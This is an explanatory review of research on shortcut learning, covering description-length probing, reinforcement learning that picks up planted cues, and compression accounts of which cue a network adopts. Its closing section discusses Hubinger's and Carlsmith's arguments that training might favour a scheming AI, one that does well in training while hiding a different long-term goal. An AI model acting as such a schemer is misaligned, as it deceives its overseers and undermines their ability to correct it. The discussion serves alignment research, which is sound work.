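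On the MNLI dataset, compression was 1.9 for BERT before fine-tuning and 3.2 after ordinary fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned model got 38.9% of the conflicting pairs right. All eight debiased models did better on these pairs and had higher compression, from 3.6 to 4.9. The most accurate of them got 75.3% right, with a compression of 4.8. Its answers depended much less on word overlap than those of the ordinary fine-tuned model, yet a linear probe could extract the overlap from it more easily.

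The pattern has exceptions. On another dataset, SNLI, two of the seven debiased models had lower compression than the ordinary model, although they relied less on overlap. Across seven combinations of dataset and shortcut, the correlation between robustness and extractability was positive in six (from 0.29 to 0.76) and negative in one (−0.26), but each correlation was computed from only six to eight models. Varying the strength of a single debiasing method gives better evidence. When Mendelson and Belinkov raised $\gamma$ from 1 to 4, which strengthens the debiasing, overlap and a related cue became more extractable.

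Debiased models don't seem to encode everything better, since their compression for nine other linguistic properties, such as tense and sentence length, mostly differed from the ordinary fine-tuned model's by no more than the variation between runs. They may encode overlap better because a model has to detect overlap to discount it, but the study didn't test this.

Mendelson and Belinkov's results are compatible with the forecasts from relative description length. Lovering and colleagues measured extractability before fine-tuning and then trained on the ordinary loss, whereas Mendelson and Belinkov measured it after fine-tuning, in models whose loss penalised the shortcut. In a fine-tuned model, a short code for a feature is no better evidence that the model uses the feature than a high decoding score.

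### What the number depends on

A cue's description length depends on the probe, the activations and the dataset used to measure it, so changing any of these can change how the cues rank.

The choice of probe limits which patterns can shorten the code. For an XOR cue, a linear probe on the input bits would leave the labels at about 1 bit each, while a probe with a hidden layer could send most of them in far fewer bits. Voita and Titov found stable results across ten settings, all using probes with one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. A linear probe, or a whole model with unfrozen weights, might not give the same order.

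In frozen models, the description length depends on the layer probed. In ELMo, the real part-of-speech tags took 173,000 bits from the lowest layer, 96,000 from the middle one and 115,000 from the top. The random tags took more bits with each layer, at 302,000, 515,000 and 717,000, because the higher layers mix each word with its context and make its identity harder to recover. The random tags took less than twice as many bits as the real ones on the lowest layer and more than six times as many on the top one.

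The comparison also depends on the number of labels. In the worked example, the easy cue's code is 77% as long as the hard cue's after 128 labels, 41% after 512 and 34% after 1,024. The first block also adds a fixed number of bits to each code. In Lovering and colleagues' toy experiment, this block contained 0.1% of the data, or 200 labels at 1 bit each. The code for detecting a 1 was only about 290 bits long, so most of its length had nothing to do with the cue. Two easy cues can therefore look almost equal even if a probe learns one of them several times faster.

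Pretraining can change which of two cues is easier to extract. In one of the simpler agreement tasks, the core cue was that the verb agrees with its subject, and the shortcut was that it agrees with the nearest noun. On sentences from the same grammar, Lovering and colleagues measured 113 bits for the core cue and 305 for the shortcut with BERT, but 463 and 348 with GPT-2. The core cue was therefore easier than the shortcut only for BERT.

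The random seed used in pretraining affects how easily a probe can extract a cue. *MultiContrievers* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) compared 25 versions of BERT that differed only in their starting weights and the order of their training data, and found that the extractability of a person's gender or occupation from a biography varied widely between versions. Training each version further to find documents relevant to a query made both cues more extractable, reduced the variation between versions, and narrowed the gap between the two cues.

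If Lovering and colleagues are right, the smaller gap should make these document-finding models slightly less likely to use gender as a shortcut for occupation. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues tested whether gender information caused a related bias, in which the models perform differently on queries about women and queries about men. The difference remained after they removed gender from the models' representations, so they attribute it to the queries or the document collection. Gender was more extractable than occupation throughout, but that did not explain the bias. Extractability correlated poorly with performance on most retrieval benchmarks, but strongly on questions that require knowing someone's gender.

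All of these tests used models less capable than current ones. BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5 date from 2018 and 2019, and the models Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues used in 2024 still started from versions of BERT. Pretraining can reverse the order of two cues, so a ranking measured on BERT may not hold for a current model, and researchers would have to measure the cues again on the model whose behavior they want to predict.

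## Minimum-description-length probing before reinforcement learning

Relative description length helped predict which cue a language model would use when every training sentence came with the correct label. Reinforcement learning provides no labels. The model writes a text, a separate program scores it, and training makes high-scoring texts more likely. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023) tested whether description lengths measured before this kind of training predict which cue the model will follow afterward.

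### How the reward makes a cue pay

The main experiment used the smallest version of GPT-2, already adapted to film reviews so that it didn't lean towards positive text. Each prompt was the opening of a film review, 16 tokens long, usually with a short prefix that carried the cues. The model continued it for 48 tokens, and a classifier trained to recognise sentiment scored how positive the text was. If $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the continuation and $M$ the positivity score, the reward was

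$$R(x,y) = \begin{cases} M(x+y) & \text{if the core cue is present} \\ -M(x+y) & \text{if it is absent}\end{cases}$$

where $x+y$ is the two texts joined together. The researchers rescaled the result to lie between 0 and 1. A policy therefore earns most by writing positive text when the core cue is present and negative text when it is absent. The cue earns nothing by itself, but it indicates which tone will pay.

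A shortcut cue that usually appears with the core cue gives nearly the same information. Cruz and colleagues controlled the shortcut's reliability by varying $p$, the share of training prompts with the shortcut cue alone, from 0 to 50%.

| Cues in the prompt | Share of training prompts | Rewarded tone | Tone if the policy follows the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | $(1-p)/2$ | positive | positive |
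| Neither | $(1-p)/2$ | negative | negative |
| Shortcut only | $p$ | negative | positive |
| Core only | 0 | positive | negative |

When $p$ is 0, the prompts form a diagonal training set. The last two rows are the conflict tests. Prompts with the core cue alone appeared only in testing. The researchers trained the model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that limits how much each update can change the policy.

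### Six pairs of cues

Before training, they measured each cue's description length in the adapted GPT-2, using the same comparisons between groups as Lovering and colleagues and averaging over five probe seeds. The table gives the lengths in bits. The last column is the relative description length, which is above 1 when the core cue has the shorter description length.

| Core cue | Shortcut cue | Core bits | Shortcut bits | Ratio |
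|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of spaces in the first 11 tokens | Opening dash | 907 | 171 | 0.19 |
| High rating out of ten | The word "review" after the rating | 207 | 117 | 0.57 |
| "Film" instead of "movie" | Opening "A" | 174 | 113 | 0.65 |
| Dollar sign, placed after any hash sign | Hash sign | 127 | 169 | 1.33 |
| Dollar sign, placed before any hash sign | Hash sign | 107 | 169 | 1.58 |
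| Opening dash | Even number of spaces in the first 11 tokens | 159 | 897 | 5.64 |

At the low end of the scale, the reward depended on whether the prompt had an even number of spaces, a cue that Cruz and colleagues designed to be practically unreadable. When training included no shortcut-only prompts, the policy followed the dash. If a prompt had a dash and an odd number of spaces, the policy wrote positive text and received little reward.

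At the high end, the dash was the core cue and the number of spaces was the shortcut. The policy earned a high reward on both conflict tests even when $p$ was 0, so it followed the intended cue although nothing in the training data favoured it.

When $p$ is 0, these two tasks use the same kinds of training prompts and reward them in the same way. Prompts with a dash and an even number of spaces call for positive text, and prompts with neither call for negative text. The tasks differ only in which cue the experimenters call core, and therefore in how they score the conflict tests. A policy that follows the dash will do badly on one task and well on the other, so the results at the two ends of the scale are the same finding.

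### How strong the link is

Across the six pairs, the average reward on the conflict tests at $p=0$ rose with the ratio. Cruz and colleagues describe the correlations as statistically significant and draw a logistic curve with a 95% confidence band, but give no correlation coefficient or p-value. The six pairs contain only four distinct contrasts, because the dash and the spaces appear twice, and the dollar and hash signs appear twice in different orders.

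The ratio also predicted how much evidence against the shortcut a policy needed. When the core cue had the shorter description length, the policy earned a high reward on shortcut-only prompts at every value of $p$. The policy needed $p$ to be 1% for the "film" pair, 5% for the rating pair and 50% for the space-counting pair.

The figure for the space-counting pair doesn't mean that the policy learned to count spaces. A policy that can't read the core cue has to choose one tone for all prompts with a dash. Positive text is right for a share $(1-p)/2$ of the training prompts and negative text for a share $p$, so positive text pays better only while

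$$\frac{1-p}{2} > p, \quad\text{or}\quad p < \frac{1}{3}$$

At 20% the policy should still follow the dash, and at 50% it should write negative text whatever the prompt. Cruz and colleagues think this happened, since the reward on prompts with both cues fell sharply at high values of $p$.

Lovering and colleagues had found a similar but much smaller rise in errors with labelled data. Exploration may explain part of the difference. A model trained on labels sees the right answer even when it gives the wrong one, while a policy that has stopped writing positive text no longer receives the rewards that would lead it to start again.

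High reward on shortcut-only prompts is also ambiguous for the easier pairs, because a policy could earn it either by following the core cue or by writing positive text only when both cues are present. Prompts with only the core cue distinguish these policies. On those prompts, more evidence raised the reward for the rating pair, but for most of the other pairs the policy did not learn the rule.

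Cruz and colleagues suggest that the rating pair did better because both of its cues are particular tokens in fixed places. Alternatively, "9/10" may already lead a language model to write praise, so the reward favored text close to what GPT-2 would have written anyway. The classifier also scored the prompt together with the continuation, so a high rating may have raised the reward whatever the policy wrote.

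### Other tasks and a larger GPT-2

Cruz and colleagues repeated the experiment with toxicity in place of sentiment, using four pairs with ratios from 0.29 to 3.42, and with GPT-2 large on three of the sentiment pairs. The reward on the conflict tests again rose with the ratio in both experiments. But in each set, two of the pairs use the dash and the spaces with their roles swapped, which leaves only one other pair for GPT-2 large. The researchers also lacked the hardware to measure description lengths in the larger model, so they used those from the smaller one. Since pretraining can change which of two cues is easier to extract, the GPT-2 large result depends on the assumption that the two models rank the cues alike.

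A fourth experiment used no natural language. A four-layer transformer with 15 million parameters took ten digits as input and generated five more. It received a reward for increasing digits if the prompt had the core cue and for decreasing digits if not. The shortcut was the presence of a 2, and the core cues were the four patterns that Lovering and colleagues used.

| Core cue | Core bits | Ratio |
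|---|---|---|
| Contains a 1 | 213 | 1.01 |
| Begins with a repeated digit | 404 | 0.53 |
| Identical neighbours anywhere | 514 | 0.42 |
| First digit equals last | 741 | 0.29 |

With 10% shortcut-only prompts, the policy earned a reward above 0.9 when the core cue was a 1, but never earned a high reward when it had to compare the first and last digits. These cue pairs share no cues with the film reviews, so they provide better independent support than GPT-2 large does.

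Cruz and colleagues discarded runs in which the policy did badly on prompts with neither cue, reasoning that training had failed. At $p=0$ this filter shouldn't favour either cue, because following either one gives the right tone on those prompts. At high $p$ it is less neutral, because a policy that always writes negative text passes it. They report the spread between probe seeds but not how many times they repeated the reinforcement learning.

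### Larger models and newer training methods

Two studies from 2026 planted cues in the prompts of models with 7 billion parameters and trained the models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which scores several answers to the same prompt against one another. Neither study measured description length, so they don't replicate the forecast. But they show that reward training still produces shortcuts in larger models, and that how easily a model can read a cue only partly determines which shortcuts it learns.

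In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model that could search the web or run Python code. The training set had 500 factual questions, which usually need a search, and 500 mathematics problems, which usually need code. In each run, they added a tag to all factual questions and then tested whether the same tag made the model search the web on mathematics problems. The table gives the increase in searches, in percentage points, on school word problems (GSM8K) and on harder problems (DeepMath).

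| Tag added to factual questions in training | GSM8K | DeepMath |
|---|---|---|
| Web index label | 39.2 | 19.9 |
| "[REFERENCE]" | 20.1 | 7.7 |
| Instruction to put the answer inside answer tags | 9.5 | 21.7 |
| Header of a Python notebook cell | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| First line of a Python script | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| "[CODE]" | 0.0 | 0.1 |

Every tag is a fixed string, so a probe would probably find them all easy to detect, and "[REFERENCE]" and "[CODE]" should be almost equally easy. Yet only the tags associated with looking things up produced many extra searches. Description length doesn't measure how readily the model connects a cue with the rewarded behaviour, which seems to depend on associations from pretraining. Cruz and colleagues mostly avoided this problem because a dash has no obvious connection with praise.

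The tags on mathematics problems did not produce extra Python calls. Yang and colleagues attribute this to competence, because accuracy on factual questions rose during training while accuracy on mathematics stayed flat. Perhaps a cue can become attached to a behaviour only if training is reinforcing that behaviour. But each condition had a single seed and only 30 training steps, so small differences in the table mean little.

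The researchers also varied how reliably the answer-tag instruction marked a factual question. The shortcut was clear when at least 80% of the tagged questions were factual, and it had almost vanished at 70%. In the film-review design, the matching share is $(1-p)/(1+p)$, so 80% and 70% correspond to a $p$ of about 11% and 18%. The shortcut therefore persisted with more counterevidence than it did in GPT-2 on the rating pair, perhaps because an unnecessary search often doesn't harm the final answer. When they subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each search or Python call that a second model judged unnecessary, the extra searches disappeared.

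Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Of Chains and Gains*, trained a model to rate image quality, rewarding it for matching human ratings. They appended one of two texts to each prompt, and in the main runs the text matched the human rating on about 90% of images. They compared the model's ratings of the same image under each text, and the table gives the average difference on a five-point scale. In control runs, they shuffled the texts so that the texts predicted nothing.

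| Text added to the prompt | Before training | After training with a predictive text | After training with a shuffled text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary rating of 4.50 or 1.50 | 0.820 | 1.372 | 0.007 |
| Good or bad image source | 0.235 | 1.360 | 0.006 |
| Neutral sentence repeated eight times or given once | −0.034 | 0.587 | −0.009 |
| Letter A or B | −0.013 | 0.108 | −0.004 |

The two texts that influenced the model before training had the largest effect after it. But neither the repeated sentence nor the letter influenced the untrained model, and training made it rely on the sentence over five times as much as on the letter. Measuring how a model already responds to a cue therefore can't replace measuring how easily it could learn to use that cue. A token count would have ranked the sentence as more complex than the letter.

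### Following a cue and having a goal

In some reward-trained systems, the preferred cue depends on chance. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line in a small maze, changing only the random seed. When the agents had to choose between a green line and a yellow gem, many went for the line and others for the gem. The researchers traced much of this difference to whether an agent had learned to detect yellow through the red or the green colour channel. A ranking of colour against shape could not predict what a single agent would do, though it might predict the share of agents that choose each. Seeds may matter less for fine-tuned language models, which start from the same pretrained weights while the maze agents started from random ones, but Cruz and colleagues' results are not enough to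 tell.

The maze is also a better setting for testing whether an agent has a goal, because an agent that finds the gem from new starting points in mazes it has never seen is choosing different moves to reach the same result. Ramanauskas and Şimşek use the term goal misgeneralization for an agent that competently pursues a goal its designer did not intend, and they measure competence separately from preference. A trained agent took about 4 steps to reach an object, compared with 96 for a random agent.

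*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies agents in similar grid worlds and has a counterpart to $p$, the share of training levels on which the intended goal and a substitute lead to different behaviour. In one environment, a share of 1% was enough for agents to pursue the intended goal if training favoured levels where the agent fell furthest short of the best possible score. Some agents trained on levels sampled at their ordinary rate pursued the substitute at shares where agents trained with this method did not.

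GPT-2's policy gives much less reason to speak of a goal. It reads a prompt, writes 48 tokens and stops. The dash determines which of two tones it uses, and the policy never has to make a dash appear, keep one in place or find another way to a positive review when the usual one fails. Two styles of continuation and a switch between them fully describe its behaviour. Both candidate policies write the same two kinds of text, and the description lengths measure how hard it is to read the switch. The experiment therefore ranks the conditions under which a policy acts in a certain way, and it contains no competing objectives to compare for complexity.

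## How the preferred cue changes with the amount of data

Most of the measures so far rank two cues the same way regardless of the number of training examples. But that number seemed to matter for constructed cues, since Paren's networks reliably learned the more predictive parity cue only when they had many examples. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty and colleagues treat simplicity bias as a preference that changes as the amount of data grows. They treat learning as compression to predict the training set size at which a network switches cues.

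### The two-part code

MDL probing counts the bits needed to transmit a cue's labels given a model's activations. A two-part code transmits labels by first stating a rule and then correcting its errors. If the rule $p$ takes $L(p)$ bits to state and leaves an average of $e(p)$ bits of correction per example, the total for $N$ examples is

$$L(p) + N\,e(p)$$

The sender pays for the rule once but pays for corrections on every example.

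Suppose a simple rule takes 100 bits to state and leaves 0.3 bits of correction per example, and a complex rule takes 1,000 bits and leaves 0.05. For yes-or-no labels, these corrections correspond to rules that are wrong about 5% and 0.6% of the time. The totals are equal when

$$100 + 0.3N = 1{,}000 + 0.05N, \quad\text{so}\quad 0.25N = 900 \quad\text{and}\quad N = 3{,}600$$

| Examples | Total bits, simple rule | Total bits, complex rule |
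|---|---|---|
| 500 | 250 | 1,025 |
| 3,600 | 1,180 | 1,180 |
| 20,000 | 6,100 | 2,000 |

For any two rules, the switching point is the difference in the cost of stating them divided by the difference in their corrections per example:

$$N^* = \frac{L(p_2)-L(p_1)}{e(p_1)-e(p_2)}$$

The rule that takes fewer bits to state gives the shorter total code on small datasets, and the more accurate rule gives it on large ones. In the test by Hermann and Lampinen, the XOR cue predicted the label 90% of the time and the linear cue 80%, so encoding the labels takes 0.47 bits per example with the XOR cue and 0.72 with the linear cue. Over the 256 training examples, the XOR cue saves about 65 bits. If the XOR rule takes over 65 bits more to state than the linear rule, the shortest code uses the linear cue.

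### A benchmark with three cues

Marty and colleagues built their benchmark from small colour images of handwritten digits. The task is to tell digits of 5 or more from lower ones, and the researchers can flip a share of the labels to make the digit a less reliable cue. They assign each image to one of two environments. In one, images labelled 0 are green and images labelled 1 are red, and in the other the colours are reversed. Some images also carry a watermark, a pattern of 32 binary pixels in the rightmost column, drawn at random from a bank specific to the image's environment.

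| | Colour scenario | Watermark scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Split between environments | 75% and 25% | 50% and 50% |
| Labels flipped | none | 15% |
| Watermark patterns per environment | none | 50 |
| Best accuracy using colour alone | 75% | 50% |
| Best accuracy using the digit alone | 100% | 85% |

In the watermark scenario, neither colour nor the watermark predicts the label alone, because the meaning of the colour reverses in half of the images and the watermark identifies only the environment. Together they determine the label exactly, even in images where the digit suggests the wrong one. To use them, a network has to learn which environment each of 100 patterns belongs to and combine the result with the colour, as in an XOR cue. This combination is unreliable in practice because it would fail in a new environment with unfamiliar patterns, while the digit would predict the label as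 well as before.

### Estimating the cost and error of each cue

To find out what a rule based on one cue costs, Marty and colleagues train networks on images in which they have shuffled everything except that cue. They then apply the online code from MDL probing (also called the prequential code) to whole networks that learn from pixels, starting from random weights. From the code length they subtract what the same labels would cost under the final network $p_N$, and they count the excess as the cost of the rule. If $p_i$ is the network trained on the examples before example $i$, this cost is

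$$L(p_N) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[-\log_2 p_i(y_i \mid x_i) + \log_2 p_N(y_i \mid x_i)\right]$$

The easy cue in the invented probing table took 172.8 bits for 1,024 labels. If its loss had settled at 0.05 bits per label, encoding the labels at that rate would take 51.2 bits, and the remaining 121.6 bits would describe the rule. Cues that a network learns from few examples therefore have rules that take few bits to describe.

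The correction cost is the network's average loss on new images from the original mixture. Partly trained networks also count as candidate rules, because a network can use the rough geometry of a digit before it learns the finer details of handwriting. At each $N$, the prediction is the cue whose best candidate gives the lowest total.

Separately, they trained ordinary networks with two hidden layers of 256 units on the unshuffled mixture, using training sets of many sizes. They averaged ten runs at each size up to 500 examples and three at each larger size. To measure reliance on each cue, they shuffled one cue at a time across the test images and recorded the fall in accuracy. The observed switch is the training-set size at which shuffling the new cue starts to reduce accuracy more than shuffling the old one.

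### Where the networks switched

In the colour scenario, networks relied on colour when they had few examples and on the digit when they had more. More data favoured the digit over the colour shortcut because colour leaves 0.81 bits of correction per example and the digit leaves almost none.

In the watermark scenario, more data had the opposite effect on robustness. Networks relied on the digit most at intermediate dataset sizes, then switched to the watermark at large ones. Because some labels are flipped, the digit leaves 0.61 bits of correction per example. With enough examples, avoiding these corrections saves more bits than memorising 100 patterns requires. Marty and colleagues point out that limiting the amount of data can therefore act as regularisation, keeping a network on simpler rules.

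The size at which networks switched depended on how the researchers set up the cues. They varied how reliably colour and digit predicted the label, and used between 1 and 100 watermark patterns per environment. A less reliable colour lost to the digit sooner, and a less reliable digit lost to the watermark sooner. By the formula, if colour were right 90% of the time instead of 75%, the switch to the digit would need about 1.7 times as many examples, as long as the costs of stating the rules stayed the same. A larger bank of patterns should delay the switch to the watermark. (A caption in the article has the larger bank bringing the switch forward, which must be a slip, since a higher fixed cost can only move the switching point up.)

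Across all configurations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 and lay close to the line of equality. Their closeness to this line is evidence of accuracy that the correlation alone can't provide, since predictions that were always ten times too high would also correlate perfectly. However, the correlation combines both scenarios. If the switch from colour happens at much smaller dataset sizes than the switch to the watermark, as the design suggests, the correlation is high partly because the two scenarios are easy to tell apart.

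The theory predicts that the preferred cue switches suddenly, but the networks changed gradually. Marty and colleagues attribute this to their candidate rules, which use separate sets of cues. Near a switching point, a network can use part of the complex cue and still draw on the simple one. In many real tasks, several cues interact and each partly predicts the label, so the shortest code may blend them and there may be no dominant cue. Marty and colleagues also used only small networks and toy images, because estimating one code length requires training from scratch at many sizes.

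Training length and batch size also affect which cue a network prefers. Li and colleagues found that networks learned a digit's colour quickly and relied mainly on the digit only later in training, and that smaller batches reduced the shortcut bias. Marty and colleagues kept the batch at 64 images and stopped training when progress stalled. A network with more examples takes more steps in each pass through them, so part of the apparent effect of data may come from longer training. Pretraining should matter too. Marty and colleagues suggest that a pretrained network has already learned some of the structure that a complex rule needs, which would make the rule less complex for that network and let it switch to the rule with less data, but they did not test this.

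### Whether the costs are independent of training

As with the parameter counts, the prediction is not circular, but the costs depend on the learning procedure, and here we can work out how closely. Let $\ell(n)$ be the loss of a network trained on $n$ examples of one cue alone. A candidate that stops learning at $m$ examples has a fixed cost equal to the area between the learning curve and its level at $m$, so its total for $N$ examples is

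$$\int_0^{m}\left[\ell(n)-\ell(m)\right]dn + N\ell(m) = \int_0^{m}\ell(n)\,dn + (N-m)\,\ell(m)$$

This assumes that the loss is the same on the shuffled and original images. The derivative of the total loss with respect to $m$ is $(N-m)\,\ell'(m)$. If the loss falls steadily, the total is lowest at $m=N$, where it equals the area under the learning curve up to $N$. The prediction is therefore that a network will adopt the cue on which separately trained networks have accumulated the smaller total loss after $N$ examples.

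That is still a testable prediction, and it differs from the more obvious guess that a network adopts whichever cue gives the lower loss at $N$. Suppose a network that sees only colour has a loss of 0.81 throughout, while one that sees only the digit has a loss of 1 for the first 200 examples and 0.5 afterwards. The obvious guess puts the switch at 200 examples. The areas under the two loss curves become equal at about 323 examples, once the digit's lower loss has offset its higher loss on the first 200. If the areas predicted the networks' switches better than the obvious guess, that would be evidence that compression adds something beyond a comparison of learning speeds.

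Measuring a rule's complexity by its written length would have predicted the wrong cue in an earlier experiment by Shah and colleagues, which set a linear cue against more reliable 7-slab cues. The linear rule leaves 0.29 bits per example to encode, or about 11,500 bits over the 40,000 examples. A 7-slab rule needs 50 numbers for a direction and six for the boundaries, which takes about 1,800 bits at 32 bits per number. With these lengths, the shortest code would use a 7-slab cue from about 6,300 examples at the latest, yet all six networks still followed the linear cue at 40,000. The two-part code could fit this result only if the number of bits assigned to a rule reflected how hard the rule is for the network to learn.

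There is also a question about what the excess bits describe, since the sender never transmits the network itself. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, regard the usual reading of the excess as a heuristic and prove a version of it. For training without randomness, they show that under certain conditions the expected excess is at least the expected value of

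$$-\log_2 T(\theta \mid X)$$

where $T(\theta \mid X)$ is the probability that the training procedure ends at the weights $\theta$, given the inputs $X$, when the labels vary. Weights that training reaches with a probability of 1 in 1,024 cost 10 bits. A network is simple in this sense if the training procedure is likely to produce it, so "training favours simple networks" comes close to being true by definition. The proof does not cover networks that fit their training labels poorly, which may exclude a digit rule that is wrong on 15% of images.

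*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) measures complexity without training anything. In one task, a transformer sees balls drawn from one of $D$ urns and predicts the type of the next ball. It can memorise the training urns and work out which one the balls come from, or it can estimate the mixture from the balls seen so far, which also works for new urns. The researchers wrote each strategy as code, added the data it needs (such as the list of urns), compressed the result with several standard programs, and used the smallest file size as the strategy's complexity.

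The general strategy is the simpler one, while memorising fits the training data better. For intermediate numbers of urns, transformers began close to the general strategy and moved towards memorising as training went on. As in the watermark scenario, more data led to a rule that transfers less well. Wurgaft and colleagues predict the log of the odds in favour of memorising as

$$\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \log 2\,\left(K_M^{\beta} - K_G^{\beta}\right)$$

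where $N$ is the number of training steps, each on newly generated sequences, $\Delta L$ is the advantage of memorising in average loss, and $K_M$ and $K_G$ are the compressed sizes of the memorising and general strategies. The correlation between the predicted preference and the transformers' behaviour was 0.98 or 0.99 in each of three tasks.

Only the compressed sizes are independent of training. The constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, which determine how much improvement in fit offsets extra complexity, were fitted to the predictions of trained transformers. If $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are 1 and both costs are in the same units, raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.5 moves the switch between the rules of 100 and 1,000 bits from 3,600 examples to about 13 million. The penalty for complexity also shrank as the networks became wider. The method can rank two strategies in advance, but predicting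 when one will replace the other requires results from similar networks that have already been trained.

We can expect this trade-off in a model that learns a task from examples in its input. Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2025) show in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* that the next-token prediction loss used to train such a model is itself a prequential code length, so reducing it means reducing error and complexity together. The image networks in the colour and watermark scenarios instead minimised their error on a fixed training set, with a slight penalty on large weights. Their agreement with the shortest code is therefore an experimental result, not a consequence of their training objective.

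### Rules that fit equally well

When two rules leave the same error per example, the term $N\,e(p)$ cancels. If one rule takes 100 bits to encode and the other takes 1,000, the first gives a code 900 bits shorter however large the training set is. The formula for the switching point then has zero in its denominator. The reported correlation can't include such cases, because it compares the training-set sizes at which a switch occurs.

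*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) supports the prediction for equal fit with a theorem about a two-layer ReLU network trained by stochastic gradient descent on data with a linear shortcut and an XOR signal. The shortcut inevitably dominates when its correlation with the label is as strong as possible, and it eventually suppresses the XOR signal. The proof concerns the training process and does not use description length, so its support for the prediction is independent in this one case.

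The amount of data can still determine which of two equally well-fitting rules a network learns if one rule becomes more complex as data is added. A network that memorises its training set fits it as well as one that has learned the true rule, but it has to store more with every new example. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) uses this to explain why some networks memorise first and generalise much later. It argues that, for equally confident answers, memorising needs smaller weights than the general solution below a critical number of examples and larger weights above it. Colour and shape rules don't behave like this, since neither needs to grow once the network has learned it.

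The goal-simplicity argument assumes that a schemer fits the training data almost exactly as well as a system with the intended goal. The two may fit it equally well, and then only the complexity of their goals would separate them. But if one system needed just 0.001 more bits of correction per example, the difference would come to 10,000 bits over ten million examples, which could outweigh a large advantage in simplicity.

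## What an argument from goal simplicity needs from a complexity measure

The argument about schemers already uses experiments with colour and shape as an analogy. In an edited talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger (2022) describes a network trained on coloured shapes, where colour and shape predict the label equally well. He says that such a network always ends up using colour, because colour is simpler and easier for gradient descent to implement. He then asks whether training an AI system would produce an aligned system or a schemer. The two would behave alike in training, so the training data can't favour either one, and the outcome depends on the inductive biases of the training process.

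"Always" overstates the evidence, because some activation functions led networks to learn a handwritten digit more easily than its brightness, and among agents trained in the same maze, some followed colour and others followed shape. But we can still examine the claim behind the analogy, that the kind of simplicity that predicts the choice between colour and shape also governs the choice between goals.

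### Why a schemer's goal might be simpler

Hubinger pictures a trained system as three parts: a world model (what it knows), an optimisation procedure (how it finds ways to reach a goal) and a goal. The complexity of the whole is then roughly

$$K(\text{system}) \approx K(\text{world model}) + K(\text{procedure}) + K(\text{goal})$$

Any system that does well in demanding training needs about the same world model and procedure, so only the last term differs.

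One kind of aligned system has the trainers' goal built in, and its weights have to specify that goal completely. Another kind aims to find out what the trainers want and do it, so it needs only a pointer to their goal, but the pointer has to lead to the right thing in every training situation. Hubinger compares this to a duckling that treats the first thing it sees as its mother, a short rule that fails when a human raises the duckling. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, such as collecting gold coins, because the goal gives it a reason to do well in training and pursue the coins later. Both aligned goals take more to specify as what the trainers want becomes more complex, but the schemer's goal does not. Hubinger concludes that the schemer is the simplest system when the training objective is complex enough.

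This argument applies if training runs converge on much the same solution whatever path they take. Hubinger has a separate argument for the case where the path matters, and it doesn't depend on simplicity.

He accepts that a schemer is slower, because it has to work out from its goal of getting gold coins that it should, for now, do what the trainers want. He thinks this reasoning takes computing time but needs no extra weights, because the system can redo it from its world model. He also doubts that a preference for fast systems would help much. He notes that in translation models, the smallest size that could fit the training data gave the worst results on new data.

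### How large the advantage is

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examines the same argument but gives simplicity little independent weight. He puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed system that understands its own situation and was trained by standard methods on varied, long tasks, mainly because many different goals could motivate scheming.

He separates three meanings of "simple". Re-writing simplicity measures the length of the program that would result from rewriting the network's algorithm in a language such as Python. It is close to Kolmogorov complexity and depends on the choice of language in the same way. Parameter simplicity measures the number of parameters the network uses to encode the algorithm. Trivial simplicity means only that something was likely to begin with. In a town of a thousand people, "the murderer is a man" is trivially simpler than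 "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog" because its initial probability is higher.

Carlsmith mostly uses parameter simplicity because parameters are a resource that training has to allocate. If a system uses fewer parameters to represent its goal, it has more for everything else, which could raise its reward. He also allows that training may favour simple functions for their own sake.

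To estimate the saving, he supposes that a model with a trillion parameters devotes at most 1% of them to concepts as complex as honesty, and that it knows at least 10,000 such concepts. Each then takes at most about a million parameters:

$$\frac{0.01 \times 10^{12}}{10^4} = 10^6$$

A schemer with a one-parameter goal would save at most a millionth of the model's parameters. A schemer also needs the concept of honesty in order to appear honest, so it can save only the parameters needed to use that concept as a goal. Carlsmith compares pleasure with wabi-sabi, a Japanese appreciation of imperfect and passing things. Wabi-sabi may take longer to learn, but once a system has both concepts, pursuing wabi-sabi need not take more parameters than pursuing pleasure.

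Goals can then differ in simplicity only if some concepts are easier to point to than others. Carlsmith imagines a numbered database of concepts, with the trainers' goal at location 12,634 and reward at location 35,364. A goal that would motivate scheming is simpler to point to if it is among the first 100 locations. In binary, the location of the trainers' goal takes 14 digits and that of reward takes 16, while a number up to 100 takes at most 7. In this toy case, pointing to the scheming goal therefore takes at least 7 fewer bits than pointing to the trainers' goal and at least 9 fewer than pointing to reward.

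He also gives a rough upper limit. If the model has $2^{50}$ concepts, an efficient code needs at most 50 bits on average to specify one. At one parameter per bit, a typical non-scheming goal takes at most 50 more parameters to represent than the simplest scheming one, or one part in 20 billion of the model's parameters.

Whether 50 bits is a small gap depends on how training turns bits into a preference. It is a negligible share of the model's capacity. But by Carlsmith's account, Hubinger imagines that training selects systems with a probability that falls as complexity rises. If each extra bit halves the probability, a 50-bit gap favours the simpler system by about $10^{15}$ to 1, and even a 7-bit gap favours it by 128 to 1. Hubinger thinks a disadvantage of 10 bits for the aligned system might be manageable, while 10,000 bits might require researchers to rebuild the training process.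 Carlsmith's estimate is reassuring if simplicity matters only because it frees up capacity, but not if the probability falls exponentially with each bit. He doesn't try to settle which is right.

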